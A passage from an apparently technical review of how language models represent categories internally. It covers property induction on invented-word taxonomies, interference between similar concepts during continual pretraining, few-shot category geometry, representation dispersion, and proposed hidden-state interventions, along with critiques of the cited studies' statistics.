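People readily assume that wrens share the properties of sparrows, which psychologists call property induction. *Latent Taxonomies* tests it with the hidden tree of invented words from the first section, so a model can't have seen the answers before. The tree has eight entities, grouped in pairs into four lowest-level categories. Each category at every level, including the root, has two properties shared by all its members. Two entities in the same lowest-level category therefore share six properties, those whose categories have the same parent share four, and the rest share two. The training sentences only pair entities with properties, as in "bisder gruffles deakly".

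One entity also receives a probe property that no training sentence pairs with its partner, the target. Each of the six entities outside this category receives a control property of its own. The study then measures

induction advantage = ln p(probe | target) − average of ln p(control | target)

If the model gives the probe property a probability of 0.04 and every control property 0.01, the advantage is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The candidates differ only in their last word and have the same number of tokens. Ten of the 12 test templates do not appear in training.

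The study continued the pretraining of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B from intermediate checkpoints. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch were about the invented entities. For the target, both models came to assign a higher probability to its partner's property than to the control properties. They assigned the probe property an even higher probability for the entity that had it in training.

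The hidden states changed correspondingly. At layer 8, the cosine similarity of two entities increased with the depth of the category they shared. A clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the two closest clusters recovered the tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia 160M, but failed in both models before the training. Eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, although the published trees come from a single run per model.

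This shows that the grouping and the induction develop together, but not that one causes the other, because the shared properties could independently make the hidden states similar at layer 8 and affect the predictions. The control average also combines two near relatives of the target with four distant ones, so it doesn't show whether induction weakens gradually with distance.

When trained on the same data, larger models showed a smaller induction advantage, both in Pythia (70M to 2.8B parameters) and in OLMo 2 (1B to 7B). Larger Pythia models also memorised individual facts faster, which may have made them rely less on categories. If induction depends on tight neighbourhoods, the larger models should also have looser categories. The study reports geometry only for Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, so it does not show whether they do.

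More pretraining before the invented words appeared generally made induction stronger. This increase doesn't simply track the tightness of ordinary categories, which in Pythia peaks within the first 512 steps.

Both the facts and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps once the invented sentences stopped. The models were also worse at learning new categories for the same entities than models that had never seen the old categories.

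A prompt could also override the trained categories. After a few examples that grouped the entities differently, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B generalised according to the new grouping. A neighbourhood measured without those examples would therefore predict the wrong partner. Measuring the hidden states after the examples would show whether the entities regroup or the model bypasses the old grouping.

### Similar concepts interfere with each other

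In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied retention with 1,000 fictional concepts. They took 500 concrete concepts, such as "dog", and 500 abstract ones, such as "love", gave them invented names, and kept facts about them from ConceptNet. They trained models on 3,075 facts, each in 30 wordings, and tested them on wordings they had not seen. The test therefore measures whether a model can recall a fact in new words, not whether it can apply the fact to a new member of the concept.

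To test interference, the team trained each target concept together with other concepts that were very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to it. They measured similarity by applying a separate embedding model to the facts about each concept. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for the target.

| Model | With the most similar concepts | With moderately similar concepts | With the least similar concepts |
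|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

Each group had 100 concepts, except in the Llama 3.1 8B experiment. With groups of 100, that model's scores were close together (0.851, 0.858 and 0.867), so the team switched to groups of 20 that were more sharply separated. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the gap was largest midway through training and then narrowed, so similarity between concepts mainly slowed learning.

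Shared answer words don't explain the interference. In a control experiment with GPT-2 Large, none of the other concepts shared an answer word with the target, but the correct answer was still 11.6 percentage points less probable with similar concepts than with dissimilar ones. Allowing similar concepts to share answers with the target raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.2 points.

This seems to conflict with *Latent Taxonomies*, where similar entities help each other, but the two studies may differ in what they count as success. *Latent Taxonomies* counts transferring a property from one entity to its neighbour as correct induction. In the fictional-concept data, each concept has one correct answer per relation, so transferring a neighbour's answer is usually a mistake. The same tendency to generalise between neighbours could therefore produce both results. The small benefit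 from shared answers fits this explanation, but neither study tests it directly.

Yao and colleagues looked for the cause in circuits rather than neighbourhoods. A concept's circuit is a small set of connections inside the model that preserves at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about that concept. Similar concepts tended to share more connections. Concepts with denser circuits tended to gain more during learning and to lose more when training moved on to invented biographies. In GPT-2 Large, both correlations were about 0.45.

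The study concludes that strongly learned concepts are also more vulnerable to forgetting. However, part of this relationship is built into the definitions. Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the score of the correct answer before learning, after learning and after the biographies:

learning = s₁ − s₀

forgetting = s₁ − s₂

The measures of learning and forgetting both contain s₁, so a concept with an unusually high s₁ scores high on both. Even if the three scores were unrelated and equally variable, the two measures would have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing s₂ among concepts with similar s₁ would be a better test.

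The team also tested whether learning one kind of fact prepares a model for another. Training on category facts ("a dog is an animal") before synonym and antonym facts improved the score on the synonym and antonym facts by 63.74%, compared with training on biographies first. The direction of the effect is more informative than the percentage, because the scores are logits, which have no natural zero. For example, if one model scores 8 and the other 10, the improvement is 25%, but adding 10 to every logit in both models reduces it to 11% without changing any probability. The results combine concrete and abstract concepts, so they don't show whether either kind is easier to retain.

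A model that recalls a fact poorly may still retain some knowledge of it. In another experiment, GPT-2 Large learned recent real-world facts and then trained on the biographies. Afterwards, its most probable next token was correct for only 1.9% of the facts. On multiple-choice questions about such facts, it chose the right one of four options 40% of the time, down from 92% but above the 25% expected from guessing. When the biography training also included the earlier training sentences for a random tenth of the concepts, next-token accuracy was 61%. If the test covered all the concepts, this is far more than the repeated ones alone could explain. Repeating the tenth with the densest circuits instead raised accuracy to 69%.

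### Learning a category from a few examples

A mathematical theory from neuroscience predicts how well a simple rule can learn a new category from a few examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, proposed it for vision. The rule averages the examples of each category and assigns a new item to the category with the nearest average. For m examples per category, and categories A and B of equal spread, the main terms of the theory are

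SNR = ½ S / √(1/(mD) + S f_B/m + S f_A)

expected error on A = H(SNR)

- S is the squared distance between the centres divided by the variance of A. For equal spreads, this is 1/CDNV.
- D is the participation ratio of A's cloud.
- f_A and f_B are the fractions of each category's variance that lie along the line between the centres.
- H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is larger than x.

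Tightness enters the formula through S, but it isn't the only thing that matters. The table uses invented values and five examples per category.

| CDNV | Participation ratio | Variance along the line between centres | SNR | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 1.25 | 10.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 2.50 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 0% | 2.50 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 5% | 1.25 | 10.6% |

Halving CDNV reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of dimensions. Extra dimensions help because an average of five examples is offset from the true centre in a random direction, and with many dimensions, a new item usually deviates from the centre at nearly a right angle to that offset. The offset therefore hardly affects which average is nearest. In the last row, a little of the variance points towards the other category, and the advantage disappears.

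If the categories have unequal spreads, S gains an extra term, (Var_B/Var_A − 1)/m. The term is negative when A is the wider category, so members of wide categories are more often misclassified.

A related theory by some of the same researchers estimates how many categories a flat boundary can divide into two arbitrary groups. For clouds with many dimensions, the number of categories per dimension of the whole space is approximately (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the cloud's radius relative to the distance between centres and D is its dimension. In this theory, R and D are measured at the points that determine the boundary. With R = 1 and D = 20, the boundary can divide about 410 categories in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and doubling D halves that number. Higher-dimensional clouds therefore reduce the number of categories that can be divided this way, although they make few-shot learning easier.

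*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) reports that the few-shot theory closely predicts errors for pairs of objects in an image model and agrees with recordings from monkey visual cortex. The same accuracy can come from different geometry. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports that accuracy differs between areas of the human visual cortex because of the distance between centres, whereas it differs across most layers of artificial networks because of the number of dimensions.

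In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied the theory to text, using several layers of Llama 3 8B. They found geometric properties, and changes across layers, that are unique to language models. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the use of such theories on language models "nascent".

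Researchers also apply this theory's classification rule outside the model, by averaging the hidden states and comparing distances. Good few-shot accuracy therefore means that the hidden states are well arranged for a simple rule, but the model itself may not use such a rule.

### Better prediction with more spread

In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025) defined dispersion as the average cosine distance between the final hidden states of different texts. They sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity and measured dispersion among passages of similar perplexity. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models, the passages that were easier to predict were more dispersed, which looks like the opposite of tightening.

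They also checked whether similar contexts spread out. They built 500 clusters of 100 contexts, with every context in a cluster followed by the same ten-word sequence. As Llama 3.2 1B trained further on Wikipedia text, its loss fell and distances grew both within and between clusters.

Growth in both distances is compatible with tightening, as in state 4 of the earlier example. The same can happen with cosine distance:

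| | Within clusters | Between clusters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After training, clusters tighter | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| After training, clusters looser | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

These numbers are invented. The finding that both distances grew fits either outcome, so we need the ratio to decide between them. Even the ratio wouldn't show whether bird words moved closer together, because the clusters group contexts by their continuation.

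Dispersion can also rise even when the vectors keep the same arrangement relative to one another. In the earlier example of a shared vector that makes up 90% of the squared length, the average cosine distance is about 0.10. Halving the shared vector raises it to about 0.31 but doesn't change any Euclidean distance between the vectors.

In one comparison by Li, Livescu and colleagues, the category of digits appears looser in better models. They measured Euclidean distances between the output vectors of digits, and from digits to ordinary words, in several versions of Qwen2.5. The distilled versions learned from the output of a stronger model. The ratio in the table comes from dividing the published distances.

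| Model | Digit to digit | Digit to ordinary word | Ratio | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, base | 0.70 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 35.0% |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 0.89 | 1.80 | 0.49 | 49.8% |
| 1.5B, distilled | 0.94 | 1.79 | 0.53 | 83.9% |
| 7B, base | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 49.8% |
| 7B, mathematics | 0.69 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 55.4% |
| 7B, distilled | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.46 | 92.8% |
| 14B, base | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.44 | 55.6% |
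| 14B, distilled | 0.74 | 1.59 | 0.47 | 93.9% |

Among models of the same size, the more accurate versions represent digits further apart, even relative to their distance from ordinary words. This makes sense for arithmetic, where confusing 3 with 8 is a serious error even though both are digits. But the versions also differ in many other ways, so the spread may not be what made them more accurate.

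The paper proposes using the sum of the two distances to choose a model, and claims that this sum ranks the Qwen models perfectly. The published distances support the claim only among models of the same size. Across all eight models in the table, the rank correlation between the sum and accuracy is about 0.4, or 0.1 with cosine distance.

### Readable from the hidden state, or used by the model?

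A classifier can accurately recover a category from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use that category, meaning that its later computation doesn't depend on it. Suppose "sparrow" has the final hidden state (3, 1) and "trout" has (−3, 1). A classifier can separate them perfectly using the first number, but if every output vector has a 0 in that position, the two words lead to the same predictions. Likewise, a difference in a middle layer has no effect on predictions if no later step depends on it.

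Neuroscientists have long had a similar debate about whether brain activity "encodes" what researchers can decode from it. A forum post on language models, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, relates its experiments to this debate with the phrase "Decodability is not function".

Concept Energy, the gradient measure from the section on pretraining, comes closer to showing what the model uses, but doesn't establish it either. That requires changing the hidden states or the weights and observing what the model does.

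Erasing one direction may leave most of a concept in place. *MANCE* (2026) compared a single overall direction for a concept with the directions that fit best around individual examples. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the angles between the overall direction and the individual ones were large. So even if erasing the overall direction had no effect, the model could still be using the concept in other directions.

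An added vector may also contain more than the concept. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) examined function vectors, which summarise a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. These vectors changed when the same task switched from open-ended to multiple-choice questions. A test of whether a model uses a concept should therefore cover more than one question format.

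### Interventions on neighbourhoods

Three experiments from earlier sections changed hidden states and then tested behaviour, but none isolated the effect of tightness. Golnari and Sanei's weight edits tightened categories slightly but also made next-token prediction worse. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure word neighbourhoods, and Appapogu and colleagues moved hidden states into a concept's region without tightening it.

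Li, Livescu and colleagues changed the distances during training. They added a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = next-token loss − λ × average cosine distance

The constant λ sets how strongly the training pushes hidden states apart. When GPT-2 Small trained on Wikipedia text alone, the extra term lowered perplexity by 1–3% after 1,000 steps. In a second experiment, the model trained on Wikipedia text and Python code, and the term pushed apart only pairs of hidden states with one from Wikipedia text and one from code. Perplexity fell by 7–15% on Wikipedia text and by 6–9% on code.

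The second experiment comes close to testing category separation, with text and code as the categories. But it doesn't show that either category became tighter, because the hidden states within each could also have spread out. The researchers also chose λ from 11 values for each learning rate, and the models were very early in training, with perplexities of 150 or more on Wikipedia text. The gain could shrink or disappear with longer training.

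None of these four experiments tests whether a property spreads further when a category becomes tighter. *Latent Taxonomies* would be a good basis for such a test, but its lowest categories are too small. They have only two members, so the centre of the target's category is halfway between the target and the entity that has the probe property. Moving the target towards that centre could simply copy information about the property from that entity.

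If each category has at least eight members, a researcher could compute its centre while leaving out the target and any entity that has a probe or control property. The researcher could then move the target to another category by adding the difference between the two categories' centres to its hidden state. If the model uses the neighbourhood, it should attribute the new category's properties to the target instead of the old category's. A random displacement of the same length should not have this effect.

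Tightness itself requires a different change, applied to every member of a category with centre μ:

h′ = μ + c(h − μ)

With c = 0.5, the members move halfway to their centre and CDNV falls to a quarter, as between states 1 and 3 of the earlier example. If tightness helps induction, properties should then spread further within the category, and less far when c is above 1. Lowering c should also make the model worse at recalling facts about individual members, because the differences between them shrink. At c = 0, all members have the same hidden state at that layer, and later layers can distinguish them only through information already held elsewhere.
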